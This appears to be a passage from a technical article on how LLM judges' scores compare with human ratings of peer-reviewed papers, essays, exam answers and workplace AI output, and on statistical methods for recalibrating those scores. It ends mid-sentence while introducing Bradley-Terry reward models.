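The average worker transcribed 42.5% of the images correctly, and the formula gives a page with that result a rating of 42.5. For any other page, the rating is a little less than halfway from the page's percentage to the average, so a worker with 30% correct on the page gets about 36. This shrinkage, described earlier, came close to the best prediction possible from a single page.

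People gave ratings about 10 points higher when they knew that a higher rating would increase the worker's pay, but GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change. Some human leniency is therefore kindness toward the person being rated.

Judges are sometimes harsher than people, which also counts against the idea that they inherit human leniency. Gemini gave most summaries a 3 or lower for fluency when experts gave most of them a 5, and strong judges scored incoherent debate speeches well below the human average. Judges may have learned how people write about chief executives, but they do not copy human raters in general.

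### Better placement without better order

Changing the scale or prompt could change the order of the texts as well as where their scores fall on the scale. The evidence so far suggests that the order changes less. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, the share of comments scored in the top third of the toxicity scale varied more than sixfold between scales, but the rank correlation with the human labels stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 for every model, prompt and scale. For film reviews, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.95. The correlation was lowest on three-point scales with whole numbers, presumably because they produce many ties.

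For examples, a dataset in which people rated only one quality gives a cleaner test than SummEval. Calderon and colleagues also tried four examples on the ratings of prompt quality from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the average probability that the judge does at least as well as a human rater, which depends on placement as well as order:

| Judge | *r*, no examples | *r*, four examples | Probability, no examples | Probability, four examples |
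|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The correlation rose slightly for two judges and fell slightly for the other two. Gemini Flash became a much better substitute for a human rater, although its correlation hardly improved.

Prompt changes do not always fix placement either. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) had a Qwen and a Gemini model predict people's ratings of videos. Qwen's predictions bunched near the middle, with a spread ratio of 0.57, while Gemini's were 0.85 points too low on average. Examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen's bunching. Gemini's low scores were harder to correct, and reasoning made them lower. However, Gemini's predictions correlated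 better with the human ratings, at 0.38 compared with Qwen's 0.24. Adding 0.85 to each of Gemini's scores would correct their average, but adding a constant to Qwen's scores would not improve their order.

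## Peer review scores and essay grades

People have long given numerical scores to research papers, essays and exams. LLM judges can differ from human raters in several ways, even when they score the same texts.

### Five judges on the same research papers

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five language models review 1,000 papers submitted between 2021 and 2025 to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences. The conferences had accepted about half of these papers, and each paper had about four human reviews. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is a small model fine-tuned on real conference reviews.

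The table gives the percentage of human ratings at each score and each model's difference from it in percentage points. It leaves out scores of 1, 9 and 10, which were rare for both humans and models. The last three rows are calculated from the full distributions.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 | OpenReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | +14 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
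| 3 | 14% | −13 | −13 | −10 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11% | −10 | −2 | −6 | +1 | −3 |
| 5 | 24% | −17 | −22 | −15 | −4 | −1 |
| 6 | 28% | −23 | +8 | −11 | +3 | +2 |
| 7 | 11% | +2 | +23 | +9 | +5 | +1 |
| 8 | 10% | +48 | +9 | +33 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Spread ratio | | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

DeepSeek's ratings had two peaks, with 59% at 8 and 15% at 2. Gemma's had a single peak at 6 and 7 and averaged about a point higher than the human ratings, while GPT-5's nearly matched the human distribution. Only Gemma's ratings were clearly less variable than the human ones in this comparison, although *PRAIB* describes LLM ratings as less variable. DeepSeek's were more spread out than the human ratings, and Qwen's were about as spread out but higher.

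The table mixes several scales because the conferences changed their forms. In 2025, NeurIPS used a scale from 1 to 6, while ICLR allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The models used the same forms as the reviewers, but the forms affect the shape of the score distributions. For example, DeepSeek gave about 146 ratings of 2, but up to 100 of them could come from the shorter NeurIPS scale, where a 2 is less extreme.

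Żurawicki and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human reviewers of each paper, then added one model to the panel:

| Panel | Alpha, ICLR | Alpha, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| With GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| With OpenReviewer | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| With Qwen | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| With Gemma | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| With DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.12 |

These figures understate the differences between models, because in a panel of four people and one model, six of the ten pairs of ratings are between two people. For a model whose distribution resembles the human one, the panel's alpha is roughly 0.6 times the agreement between people plus 0.4 times the agreement between the model and a person. By this estimate, GPT-5's agreement with a person at ICLR is a little under 0.4 and OpenReviewer's is a little under 0.3. OpenReviewer had the most human-like distribution, but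 GPT-5 agreed better with people about individual papers.

### What the longer prompt changed

Those results come from a long prompt that included the conference's form. A shorter prompt contained a brief description of a good review and a rating scale from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). With that prompt, DeepSeek gave 93% of the papers an 8 and none a 2.

| Judge | Most common ratings, short prompt | Most common ratings, long prompt |
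|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 8 (93%) | 8 (59%), 2 (15%) |
| Gemma | 8 (57%), 7 (36%) | 6 (37%), 7 (33%) |
| Qwen | 8 (52%), 9 (36%) | 8 (44%), 7 (19%) |
| GPT-5 | 7 (34%), 6 (27%) | 6 (32%), 5 (20%) |
| OpenReviewer | 6 (32%), 5 (24%) | 6 (30%), 5 (23%) |

*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) reports a similar effect for Qwen3-30B. Its scores clustered at the mean without guidelines, but spread out and followed the human scores more closely with the official NeurIPS guidelines.

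The longer prompt in *PRAIB* may have worked mainly because of its score labels. The 2025 ICLR form defines an 8 as "accept, good paper" and a 6 as marginally above the acceptance threshold, whereas the short prompt labels only the ends of the scale. Żurawicki and colleagues did not test the labels separately from the other instructions.

They compared each model's ratings of the same papers under the two prompts. GPT-5's ratings were fairly consistent, with an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For the other models, alpha was near zero or negative. That was almost inevitable for DeepSeek, which gave nearly every paper an 8 under the short prompt. It is more surprising for OpenReviewer, whose rating distribution barely changed. OpenReviewer evidently gave similar numbers of high and low ratings each time, but to different papers.

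### High ratings for weak papers

Some LLM judges give nearly the same scores to papers that human reviewers reject and papers that they accept. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, saw only the text and gave all three groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2. Showing the models the figures as well raised their scores, by up to 0.9 points for Qwen.

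*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5 separated accepted from rejected ICLR papers better than weaker models did. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. The Llama and Qwen models tested scored the two groups almost the same.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reproduced a finer distinction in the human ratings, which were higher for papers chosen for a talk than for those chosen for a poster.

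The problem also appears in real peer review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by one human reviewer's rating and compared the other reviews they received. Reviews written entirely by a language model gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of quality, and their scores were barely higher for better papers. One human rating is a noisy measure of quality, which flattens any such trend, but the human reviews were compared against the same measure.

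### Essay graders that stay near the middle

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used six instances of a small language model to grade 48 practice essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Five instances each scored one trait from 0 to 6 and commented on it: the response to the task, the handling of complexity, organisation, vocabulary or grammar. The sixth read the essay with these scores and comments, then gave an overall grade.

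The trait scores from Gemma 3 12B stayed near the middle, showing the central tendency described in the previous section, while the human trait scores, which the researchers assigned, covered the full range. The models' overall grades still agreed fairly well with the official ones. Across four models, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.59 to 0.69 with a single ordinary prompt and 0.71 to 0.81 with *MAGIC*. Averaging the five trait scores instead of asking for an overall grade lowered kappa by 0.05 to 0.19, perhaps because the average also stayed near the middle.

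Splitting the task into traits may not explain the whole improvement. The *MAGIC* prompts for argument and for the overall grade also included a hint that length matters and that a well-developed essay should have at least three or four paragraphs. The ordinary prompt lacked this hint.

The choice of essays also helps explain the high kappas. The test's publisher released these essays as graded samples, with an average of six per topic, so it probably chose them to illustrate different grades. Rangel and Davalos instead drew a random sample of school essays, and the human scores have a single peak:

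| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays out of 1,000 | 79 | 267 | 372 | 210 | 62 | 10 |

The variance of these scores is 1.13, compared with 2.92 for a set with equal numbers of each score. Suppose a judge matches the human mean and spread and has a mean squared error of 1. Then

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − 1 ÷ (2 × human variance)

which gives 0.56 for the random sample and 0.83 for the even one. The best open-weight judge on the school essays had a kappa of 0.60, but this doesn't mean that it graded less accurately than the *MAGIC* judges.

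Newer proprietary models may do better on the school essays. On the first 50, Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.75, about the same as the agreement between human raters. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Linux exam answers with two peaks

LLM judges' scores can also have two peaks when human scores do. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 short answers from a university exam on Linux commands. Three instructors marked every answer. The researchers converted the marks to percentages of the maximum and grouped them into ten bins.

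The distribution of human marks was U-shaped, with 334 answers in the 0% bin and 521 in the 90% bin, which includes full marks. Four models marked the same answers, first without the instructors' rubric and then with it. The last column gives the intraclass correlation. The first row compares the instructors with each other, and the other rows compare each model with the instructors' consensus.

| Marker | 0% bin | 90% bin | Share in these two bins | Intraclass correlation |
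|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 334 | 521 | 71% | 0.949 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 348 → 330 | 406 → 487 | 63% → 68% | 0.829 → 0.888 |
| GLM 5 | 295 → 319 | 361 → 425 | 55% → 62% | 0.793 → 0.844 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 256 → 239 | 362 → 381 | 52% → 52% | 0.809 → 0.863 |
| GPT 5.2 | 183 → 223 | 319 → 441 | 42% → 55% | 0.779 → 0.847 |

The marks from all four models peaked at both ends of the scale, but the models gave partial credit more often than the instructors did. The rubric made three models' marks more extreme, but it roughly doubled the number of Claude's marks in the 50% bin, from 90 to 181. The instructors had 133 marks in that bin, so Claude seems to have applied the rule on partial credit more generously than they did.

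The last column somewhat understates the gap between models and people, because the instructors' figure measures absolute agreement and the models' figures measure only consistency.

### Why human marks have one peak or two

The clearest reason is that only some tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. A Linux command usually either does the requested task or fails. But a research paper can have a sound method, a minor result and confusing prose, and the reviewer has to combine these into one rating.

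Rules for partial credit determine how scores are distributed between the extremes. The Linux rubric gave partial credit for answers that showed understanding despite an error, and it listed deductions for common mistakes. As a result, 133 answers fell in the 50% bin and 73 in the 60% bin, but only 139 fell in the other six middle bins combined. Without partial credit, most of these answers would have fallen in the lowest and highest bins.

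Adding up marks from separate questions can turn a distribution with two peaks into one with a single peak. On average, an instructor gave full marks to 46% of the Linux answers and zero to 29%, yet only about 5% of students had a final grade of 9 or more out of 10. Suppose an exam has 16 equally weighted questions, and a student has an independent 54% chance of getting each one completely right and otherwise gets nothing. Each question's mark is either 0% or 100%, but the distribution of the student's possible exam grades has a single peak, with a mean of 5.4 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Overall essay grades may have one peak for a similar reason, since each grade combines many strengths and weaknesses.

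How a sample was selected also affects its score distribution. A publisher that picks one essay for each grade produces a flat distribution, whatever the distribution among all test-takers. The *PRAIB* sample contains more accepted papers than a typical set of submissions, which probably raises its human ratings.

The labels on a rating scale can also create a peak. The ICLR form labels 5 as just below the acceptance threshold and 6 as just above it, and these two middle scores made up 52% of human ratings in the whole *PRAIB* sample. Averaging cannot explain this peak, because the sample contains individual reviewers' ratings.

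### Argument or surface

These studies measured length more directly than any other surface feature. In the school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for people and 0.42 for the median model. The average human score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 for the longest fifth. The median model scored the shortest fifth 0.52 points higher than people did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower, so its scores rose by only about 0.9 points.

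Much of the bunching in the models' scores is therefore associated with giving less weight to length. Giving length less weight could be a virtue, although a longer essay may also develop its argument better. A formula using only word count, fitted to 100 human-scored essays, reached a kappa of 0.69 on the rest, higher than any open-weight judge, so high agreement with these raters is weak evidence that a judge has followed the argument. But the judges did detect something besides length. When Rangel and Davalos controlled for length, the median correlation with human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36, but every model's correlation remained positive.

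LLM judges' scores sometimes track length more closely than people's scores do. On essays by English learners, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that length correlated at 0.33 with Llama-3.1-70B's scores and at 0.18 with people's. With a short prompt, the model also scored grammar 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The model scored grammar and argument separately, so its strict grammar scores do not show that it mistakes one for the other. Such strictness would matter more in a single overall grade.

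For the research papers, the written reviews give some evidence about substance. Żurawicki and colleagues used a language model to count the separate strengths and weaknesses in reviews of the 2025 papers:

| Reviewer | Weaknesses, accepted papers | Weaknesses, rejected papers | Strengths, accepted papers | Strengths, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
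| DeepSeek | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

DeepSeek wrote nearly the same number of points regardless of the decision on the paper, while GPT-5's reviews changed in the same direction as human reviews. GPT-5 mentioned 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, compared with 70% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's longer lists made matches more likely, and *PRAIB* did not check whether the criticisms were correct.

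Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found that models grading the Linux exam repeatedly marked down sound answers over a superficial difference. The answers used filenames that didn't match the reference solution, because the students had created those files in an earlier question. The researchers attribute this to a lack of human insight into what a student means, but the models marked each answer without seeing the earlier ones. Giving them the whole exam would show how much of the problem was due to missing information.

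None of these essay, exam and *PRAIB* comparisons changed the reasoning in a text while keeping its length and style the same. A direct test would be to insert a logical error into a good essay or paper and check whether the judge's score falls as much as the human score.

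## Worker ratings of AI output, and correcting a judge's scale

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares LLM judges' and workers' ratings to see how much AI output is usable for office work. The worker ratings come from a survey by Mertens and colleagues, in which people in the United States rated AI responses to workplace tasks from an occupation they said they had experience in. They rated how a manager would view each response, from 1 (needs to be redone from scratch) to 9 (superior quality without edits). A score of 7 or higher means the response is usable as it stands, so a judge's estimate of the usable share depends heavily on where its scores fall on the scale.

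The survey contains 45,796 ratings, and Lyu and Thompson tested judges on 4,501 of them. They compared 33 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-9B, and versions of Qwen they had fine-tuned on 36,649 of the other ratings. Some judges scored each response on its own, while others saw all the responses to a task, usually five, in one prompt (listwise scoring).

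### Similar order, different shares of usable work

To measure rank agreement, Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses to the same task that had different worker ratings. A judge got one point for ranking a pair in the same order as the workers and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5. All 33 judges scored above 0.5, and 25 scored at least 0.60. But a formula based only on word frequencies, fitted to the training ratings, scored 0.643, close to the best judge's 0.658.

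| Rater | Mean score | Share scored 7 or higher | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 6.97 | 61.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.74 | 3.0% | 0.595 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 5.88 | 47.6% | 0.558 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.09 | 78.4% | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.88 | 97.9% | 0.507 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 8.18 | 89.8% | 0.596 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, listwise with examples | 6.32 | 51.0% | 0.658 |

Of the 33 judges, 29 scored lower than the workers on average, and the median judge was 1.18 points lower. Each response had only one worker rating, but random errors in those ratings cannot explain the gap, because they would raise scores about as often as they lowered them. Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen ranked pairs almost equally well, yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

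Llama gave nearly every response an 8, so it gave both responses the same score in 95% of the pairs. GPT-OSS's mean was almost right, but its spread ratio was 0.83 and it overestimated the share of usable responses by 17 percentage points.

The fine-tuned Qwen gave an 8 or a 9 to 89.8% of responses and never gave a 7. In its training data, 9 was the most common rating (27%), and 8s and 9s together made up about half. The judge always gave the score it assigned the highest probability. If its probabilities for every response had matched the overall distribution of worker ratings, it would have answered 9 every time, even though the expected value would have been 6.92. Lyu and Thompson consider this kind of explanation possible but did not isolate the cause. Using the expected value as the score, instead of the most likely score, would be a simple way to test it.

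The same fine-tuned model gave scores that were too low when its prompt included examples and all five responses to a task. This prompt raised the model's correlation with individual worker ratings from 0.21 to 0.26, but lowered its correlation with the workers' average for each task from 0.22 to 0.10. Its scores had become closer to a ranking of the five responses, which gives little information about whether one task's responses are better than another's.

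Choosing a judge by how well it ranks outputs can therefore produce poor estimates of the share of work that is usable. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of the test tasks and checked it on the other half. Choosing by pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the usable share. Choosing by the error in that share reduced the average error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018.

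### When an uncompressed judge looks compressed

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested three judges that take both images and text. The judges scored 5,717 answers to questions about images, such as charts and photographs, from 1 to 5. One person had rated each answer. The table gives the judges' average error at three of the human scores:

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
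|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |

All three scored the worst answers too high and the best too low, which Kumar and colleagues describe as compression toward the middle of the scale. But a judge that uses the scale as widely as people do will show the same pattern if it agrees with them imperfectly. The line that best predicts the judge's score from the human score has a slope of

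slope of judge on human = *r* × spread ratio

Suppose that people and a judge both have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation, and that *r* is 0.6. The slope is then also 0.6. Texts that people score 5 get an average of 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2 from the judge, and texts that people score 1 get an average of 1.8, so the judge's scores look compressed. Grouping the same texts by the judge's score makes the human scores look compressed instead, with averages of 4.2 for texts the judge scored 5 and 1.8 for texts it scored 1. This happens even though both sets of scores have the same spread, because an extreme score from one rater often partly reflects an error or a preference that the other does not share.

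To check for real compression, compare the standard deviations and run the regression in both directions. The second slope is

slope of human on judge = *r* ÷ spread ratio

Dividing the first slope by the second gives the square of the spread ratio, so a compressed judge has a lower first slope than second. These figures for the three judges come from the paper's correlations and its tables of human against judge scores:

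| Judge | *r* | Spread ratio | Slope, judge on human | Slope, human on judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 1.27 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Only Phi-4's scores were clearly compressed, with about half the answers getting a 4. LLaVA-Critic's scores were nearly as spread out as the human ones, though 0.38 points too high on average. Gemini's were more spread out than the human scores, with 62% of answers getting a 1 or a 5, compared with 34% from people. The answers Gemini scored 1 had an average human score of 2.43, and those it scored 5 had an average of 4.00. Gemini therefore exaggerated the differences between answers, and stretching its scores to correct the apparent compression would make this worse.

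Kumar and colleagues also calculated how wide a range around a judge's score must be to contain the human score 90% of the time. For LLaVA-Critic, the range was 3.08 points wide on questions about charts, where *r* was 0.51, but only 2.38 points on a set of images from Wikipedia, where *r* was 0.16. They conclude that a judge can rank answers well without scoring them reliably.

Differences in the human scores probably explain much of this contrast. The errors left after the best linear prediction have a standard deviation √(1 − *r*²) times that of the human scores, which is 0.86 times for charts and 0.99 times for the Wikipedia images. If the ranges are proportional to these errors, the human scores for charts must have been about 1.5 times as spread out as those for the Wikipedia images. Larger differences in quality make answers easier to rank and also allow larger prediction errors.

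The slope is also easy to misread in the other direction. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) predicts reference scores from a judge's scores and takes a slope well below 1 as a sign of compression. That slope is *r* ÷ spread ratio, so a judge that spreads its scores too widely would also have a low slope. In Morandi's simulated data, *r* is 0.894 and the slope is 0.84, which gives a spread ratio of 1.06, so the supposedly compressed judge spread its scores slightly too widely.

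### Three ways to correct the scores

Recalibration transforms a judge's scores to match human ratings better. It starts with a sample of texts that both people and the judge have scored.

The simplest method is to shift and stretch the scores:

corrected score = human mean + stretch × (judge's score − judge's mean)

Stretching the judge's scores by a factor of SD(human) ÷ SD(judge) gives them the same spread as the human ratings. Multiplying that factor by *r* minimizes the squared error and includes the shrinkage described earlier.

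Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, not just a straight line. It sorts the texts by the judge's score and lists their human ratings in that order, first averaging the ratings of any texts with the same judge score. Wherever a rating is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of texts behind each. It repeats this until the list never falls. The resulting values are the corrected scores.

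Quantile matching replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. If 30% of the judge's scores are at or below 6, a 6 becomes the human score that 30% of the human ratings are at or below. Subasic and colleagues write this as

corrected score = *F*(human)⁻¹(*F*(judge)(score))

where *F* is the share of scores at or below a value and *F*⁻¹ turns a share back into a score.

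Here are the three methods applied to five invented texts. The judge bunches its scores together and puts texts B and D in the wrong order, so *r* is 0.6. The shift and stretch uses the factor that minimises squared error.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Judge's score | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.76 |
| Shift and stretch | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.28 |
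| Isotonic regression | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Quantile matching | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.60 |

Quantile matching reproduces the human distribution exactly, with one text at each score, but B still ranks above D. It also has a higher squared error than the shift and stretch, because it treats the judge's mistaken order as correct. Isotonic regression gives the three texts whose order was wrong the same score, which hides the mistake. Its error looks very low because it was fitted to the same five texts, and would probably be higher on new texts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports this kind of overfitting when the combined verdicts of several judges take only a few distinct values.

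None of the three methods can separate texts that the judge has tied. Suppose another judge gives A and B a 3 and the other three texts a 4. Two fifths of its scores are at or below 3, so quantile matching turns each 3 into a 2. It turns each 4 into a 5, because all the scores are at or below 4. The corrected scores are 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, with a mean of 3.8 instead of 3. Isotonic regression gives 1.5 to the first two texts and 4 to the others, which gives the correct mean of 3.

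### What the corrections achieve on real scores

Subasic and colleagues tested 17 corrections on four main judges and five datasets. Quantile matching lowered the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the median Wasserstein-1 distance by 28%, to 0.26. A regression line did almost as well on absolute error, at 0.55, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.36, almost the same as for the raw scores, probably because regression pulls scores toward the mean and so made their spread too narrow. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after correction.

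Correction can help cheaper judges more. Averaged over the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5. For most of the smallest models tested, it closed less than half the gap.

Isotonic regression predicts the average human rating, so it also narrows the spread of an uncertain judge's scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct three judges that were stricter than doctors. The correction removed the average gap between the judges and the doctors, but it also brought the tested systems' scores closer together. The paper attributes this to the scale's upper limit, since every score had to rise but none could go above 5. The narrowing that comes from predicting an average may also have contributed.

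This narrowing matters when the result depends on a cutoff. On the worker ratings, isotonic regression brought every judge's mean to within 0.003 points of the workers' mean, but the median error in the share of usable responses was still 10.7 percentage points, down from 24.0. The best corrected judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings (*r* = 0.29). Its corrected scores should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.29 × 1.94 = 0.57 points around a mean of 6.97. If they followed a bell curve, 48% would be 7 or higher, compared with 61.1% of the workers' ratings.

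Lyu and Thompson solved this by using isotonic regression to predict the probability that a worker would give a 7 or higher, then averaging the probabilities. The error in the overall share fell to at most 0.1 points. But using the workers' average share as the prediction for every response did equally well, so the accuracy came from the human ratings and did not require a judge.

### Correcting for length and style with Bridge

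A correction can change the order of texts if it uses more information than the judge's score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a model called Bridge that also uses measurable features of a text, known as covariates, such as its length. Bridge assumes that human ratings come from a hidden quality score and that the judge has its own hidden score:

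judge's hidden score = *β* × human hidden score + *γ*₁ × feature 1 + *γ*₂ × feature 2 + …

Here *β* measures how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and each *γ* measures how a feature shifts the judge's score when the human score is held fixed.

Fitting the model takes three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability for each possible score, either from its digit distribution or by sampling many answers.
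2. Find the hidden scores and cutpoints (as in the Bayesian regression described earlier) that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Use the human ratings to estimate *β*, the *γ* values and a separate set of cutpoints for people.

For a new text, Bridge subtracts the effect of the features from the judge's hidden score and divides the result by *β*. It then uses the human cutpoints to turn that value into a probability for each possible human rating.

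Suppose *β* is 1 and the *γ* for length is −0.4, so the judge is harsher than people on long texts. The judge gives two texts the same hidden score of 1.0, but one is of average length and the other is one standard deviation longer. Bridge estimates human hidden scores of 1.0 for the first and 1.4 for the second. The correction can therefore separate texts that the judge tied, and it can also reverse the order of texts that the judge scored differently.

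Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six judges gave length less credit than people did, on two datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, the judges also gave less credit than people for creative and engaging responses, and more for bold text. These are associations, so they do not prove that length itself caused the differences. The length result is consistent with the school essays, where judges also gave length less weight than human raters did.

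*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also improved a judge's ranking by including length in the correction, but attributes this to judges favouring long responses regardless of quality. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the judge, the human raters and the task, so it should be estimated from human ratings each time. Bridge can also give misleading results if it omits an important feature or if the relationship is not linear.

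### How many human ratings a correction needs

Correcting a judge's scores with a shift and a stretch requires estimating only two numbers. Morandi tested this correction on a simulated judge, using GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones. The average absolute error was 0.356 points with 100 rated texts and 0.359 with 1,500, and Morandi estimates that the correction stops improving after about 30 to 50 texts. A small neural network, which can fit a curve, reduced its error from 0.340 with 100 texts to 0.320 with 1,500.

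Morandi recommends the straight line for about 100 texts, mainly because it matched the shape of the reference distribution better than the network did, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.031 compared with 0.058. That advantage may be luck, because the line's divergence averaged 0.060 over 50 repetitions with new random data, and Morandi ran the network only once at each sample size.

The figure of 30 to 50 also applies to a judge with a correlation of about 0.9. For the worker ratings, the errors left after correction had a standard deviation of about 1.85 points on the nine-point scale. The 95% margin of error for the average correction is therefore about 0.5 points with 50 independent ratings (1.96 × 1.85 ÷ √50), and still 0.26 points with 200.

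In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, some methods update with each new rating or small batch. For these, stopping after 100 ratings left the median absolute error about 9% above the lowest reached in the same run, and stopping after 200 left it 5% to 6% above. For methods fitted all at once, using the whole training set instead of a tenth of it lowered the error by only 4.3%. Quantile matching needs only the two score distributions, so the human and judge scores can come from different texts, as long as both sets of texts are random samples of the same material. Isotonic regression needs a human score and a judge score for each text, and the hospital study used 300 expert-panel scores to fit it.

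Bridge improved on the raw judges in tests with 20 to 320 human ratings, but those tests left out covariates such as length and style. Estimating their effects takes more data, and Maia Polo and colleagues used thousands of rated responses to do it.

Every correction worked less well on BiGGen Bench than on the other datasets that Subasic and colleagues tested. The benchmark's tasks range from planning to using software tools, and each has its own rubric, so a 3 can mean different things on different tasks. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each task or criterion. Bridge did improve the judges on BiGGen Bench, which suggests that such data can be corrected, though less easily.

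### When the texts or the judge change

A correction relies on a stable relationship between judge and human scores. Morandi considers changes in that relationship the main way corrections fail in practice, but a correction can also give misleading results when only the quality of the texts changes.

For the earlier judge, which has the same mean and spread as people and an *r* of 0.6, the correction with the lowest squared error is 3 + 0.6 × (score − 3). Suppose a new batch of texts is better, with a human mean of 4 instead of 3. If the judge treats texts of each human score as it did before, its mean rises by 0.6 × 1, to 3.6. The correction turns 3.6 into 3.36, so a team would see only about a third of the improvement. Quantile matching can hide the improvement completely, because if the team recalculates the judge's distribution on the new batch but keeps the old human ratings, the corrected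 scores will again have a mean of about 3.

Changing the prompt can reverse the error that a correction was meant to remove. The fine-tuned Qwen rated responses 1.21 points higher than the workers did when it rated them separately, but 0.65 points lower with the listwise prompt. Subtracting 1.21 from the listwise scores would leave them 1.86 points below the workers' ratings. Software can cause similar shifts, as Lyu and Thompson found when some systems did not apply the instruction to turn off the model's reasoning, which changed its scores without producing an error message.

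The safest approach is to keep collecting human ratings for a small random sample of new texts and to refit the correction when the relationship between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes. The sample must include texts with middling as well as extreme judge scores, or the correction may not apply to the whole batch.

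## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparisons record which answer people preferred, but not how good they thought either answer was. A reward model trained only on these comparisons therefore has no human scores to be recalibrated against, and the shape of its score distribution depends heavily on how developers trained it.

### What the Bradley-Terry model leaves open

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

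P(people prefer A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each human choice. This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does not change the loss. For example, a reward model could add 3 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 20 from the score of every answer about tax law.

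The comparisons do say something about the size of the gap. Suppose that people prefer A in a share *p* of comparisons. The average loss is

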